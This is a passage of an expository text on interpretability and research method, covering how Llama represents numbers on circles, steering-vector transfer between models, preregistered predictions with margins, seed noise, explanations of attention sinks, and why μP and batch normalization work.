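A similar identity gives the sine. The network scores each possible answer $c$ by summing $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over its circles. The score is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$, up to a multiple of $p$.

If a language model adds in this way, rotating its internal representation of a sum from 14 to 17 should make it answer 17. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argued that language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters use such rotations and represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. Nikankin and colleagues proposed a rival account, a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range, and together favour the right answer. The two accounts may be compatible, since these neurons could get their input from the circles.

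*Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026), a blog post by an independent researcher that was not peer reviewed, directly compares a toy model with Llama-3.1-8B. The toy, a two-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters, performed division modulo 97. This amounts to subtraction, because every number from 1 to 96 is a power of one fixed number modulo 97, and dividing powers means subtracting exponents. The same kind of circles therefore works.

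Llama couldn't do modular division. At a modulus of 97 it was right 3% of the time, when chance is about 1%, and Yudin concluded that it lacked the toy model's circles. The toy model was trained only on division modulo 97, while predicting web text rarely requires it. Since Llama had no ability on this task to explain, the only remaining test was whether it uses circles for counting tasks it can do.

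Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, had reported that it does, and Yudin reproduced the result. The method uses linear probes, functions fitted to read a quantity from a model's activations. At layer 18, six pairs of probes could read a number's position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Several periods are useful because each separates different numbers well. For example, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

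To test whether the model uses these circles, Yudin rotated the activations so that the probes read a different sum. Llama then gave the new sum 60% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. The same edit worked on questions such as "What day is six days after Sunday?", although the probes had been trained only on addition. It produced the intended weekday 55% of the time (14% by chance) and the intended month 65% of the time. A coincidental pattern in the addition prompts probably wouldn't carry over to these questions, so this is fairly good evidence that several counting tasks share the circles.

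Ablation gave a less clear result, since removing all 12 probe directions from layer 18 lowered accuracy only from 92% to 86% on addition and from 69% to 67% on weekdays. Yudin then fitted new probes to what remained and kept finding usable circles until he had removed about 36 dimensions. Even removing such directions from eight layers at once left accuracy at 29% on weekdays and 44% on months, well above the 14% and 8% expected by chance. Llama therefore seems to have other ways of counting, possibly including simple heuristics.

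These ablation figures need checking. In another experiment, removing 12 newly fitted directions from layer 18 alone cut weekday accuracy to about 25%, far below the 67% from the first experiment and even below the 29% after ablating eight layers. Yudin does not explain the discrepancy. The steering results are stronger evidence for now, partly because they repeat a result Goodfire had already obtained.

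### How hard to steer

Steering the toy model by rotating its seven main circles together produced the intended answer 95% to 100% of the time, but rotating one circle alone worked only 1.7% of the time. Yudin expected that changing every copy of the number at once would also help in Llama, so he applied the rotation to layers 18 to 22, which all seemed to carry a copy.

Control over weekdays fell from 44% in the single-layer version of this experiment to 6%, and control over months fell from about 60% to zero. Results for addition fell only slightly. Yudin attributes these drops to the strength of the edit, because five large changes in a row push the activations far outside the model's normal range. Results at a single layer support this explanation. Halving the strength from Goodfire's setting raised success from 45% to 65% for weekdays and from 66% to 79% for months, while doubling it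 brought both close to chance.

A researcher who had tried only the five-layer version would have concluded that Llama doesn't use the circles that represent months. The prediction that rotation changes the answer also assumes that the intervention has a suitable strength. Almost any strength worked in the toy model, but only a narrow range worked in Llama.

Replacing the whole activation avoids this problem. Yudin averaged the layer-18 activations over prompts whose answer was Monday, did the same for the other days, and inserted points along a curve through these averages. Llama's answers moved from Monday to Friday in the right order. Inserting the halfway point on a straight line between the Monday and Friday averages produced Sunday. But this method tests the circle explanation less strongly than rotation, because an activation copied from prompts with the answer "Thursday" should tend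 to produce "Thursday" however the model represents days.

### Carrying a direction to another model

Researchers can transfer a steering direction from a small model to a large one in two ways. They can derive a new direction by repeating the original procedure in the large model, or they can convert the small model's vector using a map fitted between the two models' activations.

Yin and Steinhardt derived directions afresh in all 12 of their models. For each task, they summed the average outputs of the top 2% of function-vector heads:

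$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^t$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads. They added this vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the model, using prompts with shuffled answers that no longer showed what the task was. As a control, they built vectors from randomly chosen heads. The function vector restored most of the accuracy that each model had with correct examples, except in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. They suspect that this model's unusually small heads are to blame. Since Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters did respond, size alone can't be the reason.

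In such an experiment, researchers transfer a procedure from the small model to the large one. If it works, the same steps find a direction with the same effect in both models, without a fitted map between them.

A fitted map weakens the test because the map has already learned from the large model. Let $f(h) = Wh + b$ be the fitted map, where $h$ is an activation of the small model. If the steering vector is a difference between two averages, converting it gives

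$$W\left(\bar h^{+}_{S} - \bar h^{-}_{S}\right) = f(\bar h^{+}_{S}) - f(\bar h^{-}_{S}) \approx \bar h^{+}_{L} - \bar h^{-}_{L}$$

$S$ and $L$ stand for the small and large model, and plus and minus mark prompts with and without the behaviour. The offset $b$ cancels. If the map is accurate on these prompts, the converted vector is almost the same as one computed directly in the large model. This may be why the vectors that Bello and colleagues converted from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B mostly acted like vectors built in the larger model. A full matrix between those two models has about 8.3 million entries, all fitted to the larger model's activations.

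A converted vector can work even if the two models use different mechanisms. For example, a small model might recognise dogs by a list of breed names and a large one by context. Both would have a direction that separates text about dogs from other text, and the map would connect the two directions because activations along them rise and fall on the same text. Steering along the converted direction would make the large model mention dogs, even though it doesn't use the small model's method of recognising them.

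Random directions are only a partial control. Vitenko's did not shorten the output, so the content of his real direction must matter. But random directions are unrelated to hesitation, which the real one suppressed, so they can't show whether the small model's mechanism carried over or the map merely matched a sign of hesitation in one model to a sign of hesitation in the other. A better control would be a direction that also distinguishes hesitant from confident text in the small model but has no effect when added there. If that direction shortened the large model's output just as well, the map's matching would explain the effect.

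## How should the expected effect be written down before the test?

Researchers can easily disagree about whether a transfer succeeded if nobody said beforehand what would count as success. Softpick, the replacement for softmax that lets a head output zero, removed the attention sinks at 1.8 billion parameters but raised the loss, and either result could have been presented as the main finding. Writing down a prediction before the large run avoids this, provided that other people can score it without asking its author to explain it.

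### What the prediction should state

The bracket researcher from the opening example expected her length-dependent factor to cut the share of brackets left open at 400 tokens from 12% to about 2% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Here is how she might write that prediction so that others could score it.

| Item | Her prediction | Reason for stating it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share of 400-token brackets left open in 2,000 test programs | Two measures of one phenomenon can disagree |
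| Direction | It falls | A rise would count against dilution, however small |
| Size, with an interval | By 10 points, give or take 3 | Many explanations predict some fall, but few predict this one |
| Variation with model size and strength | The same fall at 1 billion parameters; about 5% left open at half strength | An unrelated side effect is unlikely to follow the same pattern |
| What stays the same | 2% left open at 40 tokens | A general improvement would help short passages too |
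| Acceptable cost | Loss on prose at most 0.01 higher | A damaged model may lose the phenomenon along with much else |
| Control intervention | Multiplying the scores by a constant changes nothing | The benefit should come from the dependence on length |
| Failure | A fall of less than 5 points although the weight on the bracket rose | She can't redefine failure after seeing the result |

The half-strength figure comes from the explanation. Halving the added part of the factor gives the bracket an attention weight of 0.64 at 400 tokens. The model leaves 12% of brackets open when the weight is 0.27 and 2% when it is 0.79, and a straight line between those points gives about 5% at 0.64. The control works because the network could already multiply its scores by a constant by making its queries longer.

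A fall of 6 points would be outside her interval but wouldn't meet her definition of failure. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) records any value outside its interval as a miss, even if the direction was right. It also makes each interval at least 3 points wide on either side, so that a prediction based on a single earlier result doesn't look more precise than it is.

### Getting the size from a ladder of models

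Measuring an effect in one small model doesn't show how the effect changes with size. To estimate this, researchers can train a ladder of models of several sizes, with and without the intervention, then fit a trend to the differences and extend it to the large model. MIT News reports advice to start with five models spread over a range of sizes.

Wang's experiments with a gate on the values, at four sizes from 10 million to 350 million parameters, can be used to predict the effect in a larger model. A straight line fitted to his loss reductions against the logarithm of model size, with more weight on the more precise measurements, rises by 0.0024 for each tenfold increase in size. At 3.5 billion parameters, the line predicts a reduction of 0.0097, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.0145. If the new measurement's error is as large as the error at 350 million parameters, any result from about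 0.003 to 0.017 would be consistent with the trend.

This interval assumes that the line is straight. If the effect stopped growing at 50 million parameters, the best forecast would be 0.006, and four points are too few to rule that out. The choice of curve can matter much more when researchers forecast the loss itself. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law with no lower limit predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a constant for unavoidable loss cut the average error on LAMBADA from 22.0% to 5.9%.

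Forecasts also get worse the further they extend beyond the small runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the slope widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of that distance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, find that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow outside the range of the data, so a careful researcher would use wider intervals than the formula gives.

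With a consistent training recipe, loss forecasts can still be very accurate. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a fit that predicted larger runs to within 0.5% after its coefficients were frozen. Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the team's preregistered forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model was within 0.2% of the final loss. But 0.2% of a loss of 2.5 is 0.005, about half the effect predicted for Wang's gate. When the effect is this small, a forecast of the unmodified large model's loss is not precise enough, so the researcher still has to train that model.

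### Seed-to-seed variation

Two runs with the same recipe end at slightly different losses if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. If the standard deviation between such runs is $\sigma$, and each version of the model has $n$ independent runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

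*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a $\sigma$ of 0.0082 for models with 300 million parameters. With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.0116, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. With three runs of each, the standard error is 0.0067. These models were trained on only 200 million tokens, and $\sigma$ may be different after longer training. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a $\sigma$ of 0.0033 for a model with 5.5 million parameters when only the initial parameters vary.

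A single run can even show an effect in the wrong direction. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three pairs of 3-billion-parameter models to test whether training on artificial data first helps a model retrieve text verbatim. The loss on this task fell by 0.033 on average but rose by 0.014 in one pair.

Benchmark scores vary with the choice of questions and from one training run to another, but researchers usually report only the noise from the choice of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts that noise at 3.4 percentage points for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and finds that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Averages over many benchmarks are steadier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeats the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter run with three different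 sets of data. Scores on ARC-Easy ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%, but the average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Complete reruns would probably vary more, since these three shared nine tenths of their training.

Few groups can repeat a large run, but they can estimate the noise between runs from how much scores fluctuate over the last checkpoints of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the initial parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86). The two kinds of noise can be strongly correlated without being equal, so a researcher should first measure the ratio between them at a model size where she can repeat runs.

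### Why "no loss in quality" needs a margin

Researchers often write that a remedy does no harm because they found no significant difference in quality, but a small or noisy experiment can miss considerable harm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing an equivalence margin, the largest difference one would still call "the same", before the experiment. The evidence supports equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides. To claim that a remedy does no harm, researchers only need to show that the interval stays within the margin on the harmful side, which statisticians call non-inferiority.

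Suppose the margin is a loss increase of 0.02. If the interval for the increase runs from −0.015 to 0.045, the difference isn't significant, but the remedy could be doing more than twice the acceptable harm. If the interval runs from 0.003 to 0.015, the difference is significant, but the remedy passes because the whole interval is below the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares language models on English and Korean puzzles, has real examples of the second case. Four models had detectable differences between the languages, but these were at most 4.8 points, well within a margin of 10.

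The margin needs a justification beyond being a round number. For a weight-loss trial, *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) sets the margin at 5.62 pounds, half the 11.24-pound difference that earlier research found between similar treatments. The same rule would give a margin of about 0.02 for attention, because the best gate in the Qwen team's 15-billion-parameter comparison lowered the loss by 0.045.

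Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the data can nearly always find one that fits. *PRISM* (2026), on editing the activations of models that call software tools, handles this openly. A reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points, and all five comparisons fell within it, but the paper calls the result exploratory because the outcomes were already known. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that the data support. For a loss increase $d$ at the usual 5% level, this is

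$$\delta = d + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

Softpick's loss was 0.004 higher than softmax's at 340 million parameters, with one run each. Using the standard error of 0.0116 from the 300-million-parameter models, $\delta$ is 0.023, so this comparison can't quite show that softpick raises the loss by less than 0.02. Three runs of each version with the same gap would have lowered $\delta$ to 0.015.

### A prediction for Softpick, written afterwards

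The prediction below is a reconstruction made after the fact, not one that Zuhri and colleagues published. It uses their results at 340 million parameters to predict those at 1.8 billion. Its margins are illustrative, and anyone choosing margins now can check the 1.8-billion results first.

To limit that freedom, most of the margins follow one rule. A wanted effect should be at least half as large as in the small model, and a side effect at most twice as large. At 340 million parameters, Softpick lowered the kurtosis of the activations by a factor of 98, so the minimum for the large model is a factor of about 10, which is half as large on a logarithmic scale. Rounding the parameters to 3 bits raised Wikitext perplexity by 45% with softmax and by 30% with Softpick. Softpick therefore made the rise 34% smaller, and the minimum is 17%. In the small model, 9.1% of Softpick heads were dead, meaning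 that they output almost nothing for at least 95% of tokens, so the maximum is 18.2%.

The limit for the loss is the margin of 0.02, because the limit from the rule, twice 0.004, is smaller than the variation between seeds.

| Item | Prediction for 1.8B | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax model has sinks to remove | Sink rate above 10% | 15.0% | Hit |
| Sink rate with Softpick | Below 5% | 0.0% | Hit |
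| Kurtosis | At least 10 times lower | 34 times lower | Hit |
| Perplexity rise from 3-bit rounding | At least 17% smaller | 20% smaller | Hit |
| Dead heads | At most 18.2% | 20.9% | Miss |
| Training loss | At most 0.02 higher | 0.12 higher | Miss |
| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | At most 1 point lower | 3.9 points lower | Miss |
| Sink rate with weights rescaled to sum to one | Below 5% | Not reported | Open |
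| Control: rectified softmax | Keeps at least half the sinks | Not run at this size | Open |

The explanation fails if Softpick keeps more than half of softmax's sink rate, and the remedy fails if the loss exceeds its margin. By these criteria, the explanation passed and the remedy failed. The loss gap is about ten times the borrowed standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Whether a prediction passes can depend on its wording and its margin. A prediction that "the sink rate will fall by 63 points, as it did at 340 million" would have missed, because the larger softmax model's sink rate was only 15.0% to begin with. If wanted effects had to keep three quarters of their size instead of half, the kurtosis result would still pass, but the rounding result would miss.

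The prediction leaves out how the effect should change with the strength of the intervention and with model size. Softpick has no strength setting, although using it in only half the layers might serve as one. We can't estimate a trend from one small size, so the prediction could only assume that the loss gap would stay about the same. A third pair of models with around 800 million parameters might have shown the gap widening before the largest run.

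### Preregistration in machine learning

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, design and planned analysis before the experiment begins. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) traces the practice to clinical trials and notes that people use the word whether or not reviewers must approve the plan. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) favour registered reports, which require that approval. Machine learning conferences have held several workshops that accepted only preregistered work, according to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021).

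Registration without review takes almost no effort. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the researchers wrote a prediction of 0.435, give or take 0.03, to a file before they collected the data. They recorded the file's timestamp and its hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. These records stayed in their own project repository, so outsiders have to trust the date. Posting the hash publicly before collecting the data would let outsiders check it.

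A numerical forecast takes more compute because it relies on a series of smaller training runs. *Meta Models* (2026), which reanalyses Marin's forecast, counts 81 smaller runs, the largest of which used 1/333 of the final run's compute. Together, the smaller runs could have used up to a quarter of the final run's compute. To predict the effect of an intervention, a group would need two models at each size, one with the intervention and one without.

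A forecast without an interval is also hard to score. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes how the same team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. The model reportedly reached a lower loss, but whether the forecast was accurate depends on how large an error the team had allowed for.

The main objection is that researchers can't specify exploratory work in advance. Someone looking for a mechanism in a small model doesn't know which heads she will ablate next week, and a plan that stopped her from following up a surprising result would do harm. *Perspectives on Machine Learning* notes that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits the development of new methods. It suggests registering the tuning procedure instead of the final settings, or running preliminary experiments first.

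For a transfer test, the second suggestion resolves most of the objection. All the work on small models can stay exploratory, and only the final run on the large model needs a registered prediction. By then the researcher has an explanation, an intervention and a ladder of smaller models to base the predicted numbers on. She will also have planned most of the large run already, because it is so expensive.

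She should state in her plan how much tuning each version will get. The blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that researchers often unintentionally tune their own method more than the baseline, which can make their method look better than it is. She should also state when she may repeat the run. She can fix a bug and start again if a manipulation check shows that the bug left the attention scores unchanged, but she can't rerun the test just because the loss is disappointing.

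## How can an intervention succeed when the explanation is wrong?

An intervention can have its predicted effect in a large model even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Other explanations may predict the same effect, as several do for gated attention. The intervention may work through a different mechanism from the one proposed, as seems to happen with the maximal update parametrization, a set of rules for choosing learning rates. Or it may help almost any network for a general reason, as batch normalization does.

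### Five explanations for one gate

In the Qwen team's comparison of 15-billion-parameter models, adding a gate to each attention head's output cut the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. At least five explanations of attention sinks are consistent with that result. The table gives a strict reading of each explanation.

| Account | Why the sink exists | Prediction for a gate on the head's output |
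|---|---|---|
| Surplus attention | Softmax has to place unused weight somewhere | The sink stays, because the weights still sum to one |
| Do-nothing | A head needs a way to output almost nothing | The sink goes if each head's gate can close at each position separately |
| Over-mixing | Tokens would otherwise blend into one another | The sink shrinks as the gate reduces blending |
| Implicit bias | A head needs to add the same vector everywhere | The sink stays, because multiplying the output can't add a constant |
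| Mutual reinforcement | Attention to a token and the shrinking of its value drive each other | The sink goes if the gate relieves the pressure on the value |

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed the implicit-bias account in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They argued that a sink's contribution to the head's output hardly changes from one input to the next, so it acts as a constant. Gu and colleagues describe a similar bias in the attention scores. The first token's key has a smaller norm than other keys, but it points in much the same direction as the queries, so it scores highly with nearly all of them.

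The gate's success refutes the surplus-attention and implicit-bias accounts if they are read strictly, but both are easy to repair. Surplus attention does no harm behind a closed gate, so it no longer has to collect on an uninformative token. For implicit bias, another part of the network could supply the constant vector. The survey by Su and colleagues already treats surplus attention and the do-nothing account as one theory. After such repairs, all five accounts predict the gate's success, so the headline result can't be used to choose between them.

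### The over-mixing account

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that every attention layer blends information from different tokens. With enough layers or a long enough text, the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. A sink with a tiny value slows this down, because attention to it blends in almost nothing.

They measure blending by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input alters token $j$ at the last layer, and they derive a limit on it:

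$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{k} \bar\alpha_{j,k_{L-1}}^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha_{k_1,i}^{(1)}$$

Here $v$ is a token's vector, $L$ the number of layers and $C$ a constant. Each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the attention weights between two tokens in one layer, plus a term for the residual stream. The sum runs over every path from $i$ to $j$. If a sink receives 80% of the attention, the other weights fall to a fifth of their size, so a path with three hops between tokens carries 1/125 as much. The limit does not account for how a change to one token alters the attention weights.

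More layers and longer texts mean more blending, so Barbero and colleagues predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with at least 80% of their attention on the first token rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. The researchers also trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, using the same total number of tokens. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at greater lengths, while validation losses were similar.

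The Llama result fits the do-nothing account as well as it fits over-mixing. The largest model has 16,128 heads and the smallest has 1,024, and if heads become more specialised as their number grows, each will be inactive more often. The effect of text length is better evidence for over-mixing, because the do-nothing account doesn't obviously imply it.

Barbero and colleagues also changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further without the start marker, which serves as the sink. But removing the marker may simply have broken the model. In their own 120-million-parameter models trained with a fixed start marker, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

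### Where the accounts disagree

A gate that is the same for every input helps to separate over-mixing from the do-nothing account. If a model only needed less blending overall, training could shrink the matrix $W_O$ that writes each head's output, and the model would need neither a gate nor a sink. A fixed gate $g$ adds nothing to this option, because the network could absorb it into that matrix:

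$$\Big(g \odot \sum_j a_{ij}v_j\Big)W_O = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}v_j\Big)\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W_O$$

The fixed gate left most of the sink in place, while a gate that could close separately for each head and position nearly removed it. Heads therefore seem to need blending at some positions but not others, as in the do-nothing account. Over-mixing may still explain why blending at the wrong positions is harmful, in which case both accounts are right.

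Qiu and colleagues compare six gates, which have the same order by average opening as by strength of the sink. The two gates with the weakest sinks were 12% and 17% open on average, the fixed gate 34%, and the gate that can't fall below one half 65%. This pattern is consistent with over-mixing, but the average opening doesn't measure how much blending takes place, because a larger $W_O$ can make up for a gate that is mostly closed.

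The fixed gate also achieved about 41% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this gain to non-linearity, but a fixed multiplier is linear. The gain must come from some effect on training or from chance, and neither depends on letting heads turn off.

Mutual reinforcement and the do-nothing account predict different results from gating the values. The gate should relieve the pressure on the sink's value, so the sink should shrink substantially if mutual reinforcement is right. Most of the sink remained, which favours the do-nothing account. Implicit bias can be tested by adding an input-dependent vector to the head's output instead of multiplying the output by a gate. The added vector can supply a constant but can't easily silence a head, so the sink should disappear if heads need a constant and remain if they need silence. Qiu and colleagues trained such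 a model, which reached a perplexity of 5.821, but they left it out of their main comparison of sinks. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, an extra position with a value of zero took over the sink's role. That position contributes no constant, so the result counts against implicit bias.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, by Qiu and colleagues, also proposes that a sink lets a head adjust the size of its output, with silence as only the extreme case. The gate that can't fall below one half lets a head adjust its output somewhat but not silence it, and this gate hardly weakened the sink. Either heads need to be able to go silent, or they need to adjust their output by much more than a factor of two.

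### The spectral analysis of gating

Production models already use this gate, but Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, still describe the reason it suppresses sinks as unclear. They look for the sink in what a head outputs instead of in its attention weights. Let $Y$ hold the outputs at all positions, one row for each, with $d$ entries per row. If the values had no preferred direction, the similarities between positions would on average be

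$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{d}\,YY^{\top}\right] = \sigma^2 \sum_j A_{:,j}A_{:,j}^{\top}$$

where $A_{:,j}$ lists the attention that token $j$ receives from every position and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the values. A sink has one very large column, which gives many positions a common pattern in their outputs. The strength of a pattern is an eigenvalue of this matrix. For pure noise with unit variance and $n$ positions, eigenvalues rarely exceed $(1+\sqrt{n/d})^2$, which is 2.25 for 512 positions and 2,048 entries. A larger eigenvalue is a "spike".

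In a gated Qwen model with 1 billion parameters, the spikes were weaker and less similar to the sink columns after the gate than before it. Kim and colleagues prove that a gate with values between 0 and 1 can't strengthen such a pattern, but this holds for every pattern, not just those due to sinks. The gate kept 4.7% of the raw energy in the patterns most aligned with sinks and 4.4% in the least aligned, so it reduced both by about the same proportion. A clear difference appeared only after the researchers standardized each entry across tokens, which changed the figures to 74.0% and 94.5%.

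Kim and colleagues also studied gradients, which are relevant to mutual reinforcement. In a 410-million-parameter model without a gate, the gradient reaching the first token's value was about 25 times the average for other tokens. In a gated model, it was under 6 times the average. To isolate the gate's direct effect, they held the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and recomputed this gradient with and without the gate. The gate reduced it in every layer. This supports the claim that attention puts pressure on a sink's value. But, as they acknowledge, the gate can reduce that pressure while the sink stays in place, so the gradient result doesn't explain why attention leaves the first token.

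Some preference for a sink remains after gating. An end-of-text marker placed three quarters of the way through a passage was the strongest sink 99% of the time in the gated model and 95% in the ungated one. It received 8.6% of the attention in the gated model, compared with 23.7% in the ungated one. The gate apparently reduces heads' reliance on a sink without changing which token serves as the sink.

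### Learning rates that transfer for another reason

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, lets engineers tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. Its explanation concerns how far each training step moves a layer's output. A layer multiplies its inputs $X$ by weights $W$ to give $Y$, and a training step changes the weights by $\Delta W$ and the output by $\Delta Y$. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, write the relative change as

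$$\frac{\lVert \Delta Y \rVert}{\lVert Y \rVert} = \frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W}\cdot\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

The alignment $\alpha$ measures how closely the update, or the weights, point along the inputs. μP is designed to keep the left side the same at every width. At the start of training the weights are random, so $\alpha_W$ is about $1/\sqrt{C}$ for a layer with input width $C$. Updates are built from the inputs, so μP assumes that $\alpha_{\Delta W}$ doesn't depend on width. The ratio $\alpha_{\Delta W}/\alpha_W$ then grows as $\sqrt{C}$, and relative updates have to shrink as $1/\sqrt{C}$ to keep the left side constant.

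For Adam, this means dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by $m$ when the network becomes $m$ times wider. A rate of 0.004 at width 128 becomes 0.00025 at width 2,048. μP also has rules for the output layer and scaling attention scores, though Kosson and colleagues cite evidence that learning rates transfer equally well without them. Under μP, the best base rate (the rate before the division) should stay the same as width grows.

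The prediction has held up well. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) tuned the training settings of a 40-million-parameter model, transferred them to a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. Several language models with public training recipes, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM and Falcon-H1, have since used versions of μP.

Kosson and colleagues found that the assumptions behind the rule hold only briefly. In LLaMA-style networks, the alignment ratio started at a value that depended on width but soon fell to about 1 at every width. One reason is the size of the batch, the set of tokens that contribute to each update. μP's assumption suits updates in which each token's own contribution dominates. If tokens are uncorrelated, interference from the other $B$ tokens in the batch outweighs that contribution by a factor of roughly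 $\sqrt{B/C}$, where $C$ is the number of inputs to the layer. Their batches had 1,048,576 tokens, so the factor is about 13 for a layer with 6,144 inputs and 91 for one with 128. Early in training, the tokens' gradients are highly correlated, which hides the problem for a while.

Once the ratio is about 1, relative updates should no longer shrink with width. In their account, weight decay is what prevents them from shrinking. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and a decay setting of $\lambda$, each AdamW step scales the old weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. Decay and updates eventually balance, and from then on

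$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert} \propto \sqrt{\eta\lambda}$$

An engineer who makes a network 16 times wider and divides the learning rate $\eta$ by 16 can either leave the weight decay $\lambda$ unchanged or multiply it by 16. Leaving $\lambda$ unchanged makes relative updates late in training four times smaller, as μP prescribes. Multiplying it by 16, which researchers call independent weight decay, keeps those updates the same size and so overrides μP. If μP's explanation held throughout training, leaving $\lambda$ unchanged should transfer better. But independent weight decay transferred better in networks with up to 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, as four other groups had also found.

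μP still helps, but in their view mainly as a warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training. Compared with an unscaled run of the same network, relative updates begin $m$ times smaller and gradually catch up. In a simplified model with a constant learning rate, the scaling factor after $t$ steps is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(m^2-1)(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}}}$$

With $m=16$, $\eta=0.004$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the factor starts at 1/16 and reaches one half after about 5,600 steps. Real networks caught up sooner.

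Kosson and colleagues then removed μP's scaling and tried using warmup alone. Learning rates transferred poorly with ordinary linear warmup, even when it lasted for half of training. Adding an exponential warmup that started at $1/m$ could make them transfer well, but it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Warmup therefore seems to be most, though perhaps not all, of what μP contributes.

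μP's theory describes very wide networks, where the batch is small compared with the width, and Kosson and colleagues agree that its assumptions fit that case. Their measurements also support its central aim, since learning rates transferred well when the relative change in the output stayed the same across widths. But μP's rule for keeping that change the same fails after the first part of training. Kosson and colleagues tested only AdamW, and they cite a rival explanation of independent weight decay from Wang and Aitchison, who treat the weights as a running average of past updates and argue that the average should cover the same stretch of training at every width.

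An engineer who took μP's success as proof of its assumptions would have good reason to leave $\lambda$ unchanged, and the learning rate would then transfer badly.

### Batch normalization

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 to solve a specific problem. As the early layers of a network learn, the inputs to later layers keep changing, and the later layers have to keep adapting. They called this internal covariate shift. Their remedy standardizes each channel over the current batch:

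$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the channel's mean and variance in the batch, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. An image classifier with this change matched the original's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Many later networks used it, so it transferred very well.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues added random noise after each normalization layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without batch normalization. If batch normalization helped by stabilizing these inputs, its benefit should have disappeared. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one and clearly better than the one without normalization.

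Random noise differs from the gradual drift that learning causes, and a network might average the noise out. So Santurkar and colleagues also measured the drift itself, as the change in a layer's gradient when the layers before it were updated. Batch normalization often failed to reduce this change and sometimes increased it.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposes that normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient at one point stays a good guide over a longer step. That would help in most networks, whether or not shifting inputs had been a problem. Other ways of normalizing gave similar benefits without controlling the mean and variance in the same way.

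### Controls, graded strength and side effects

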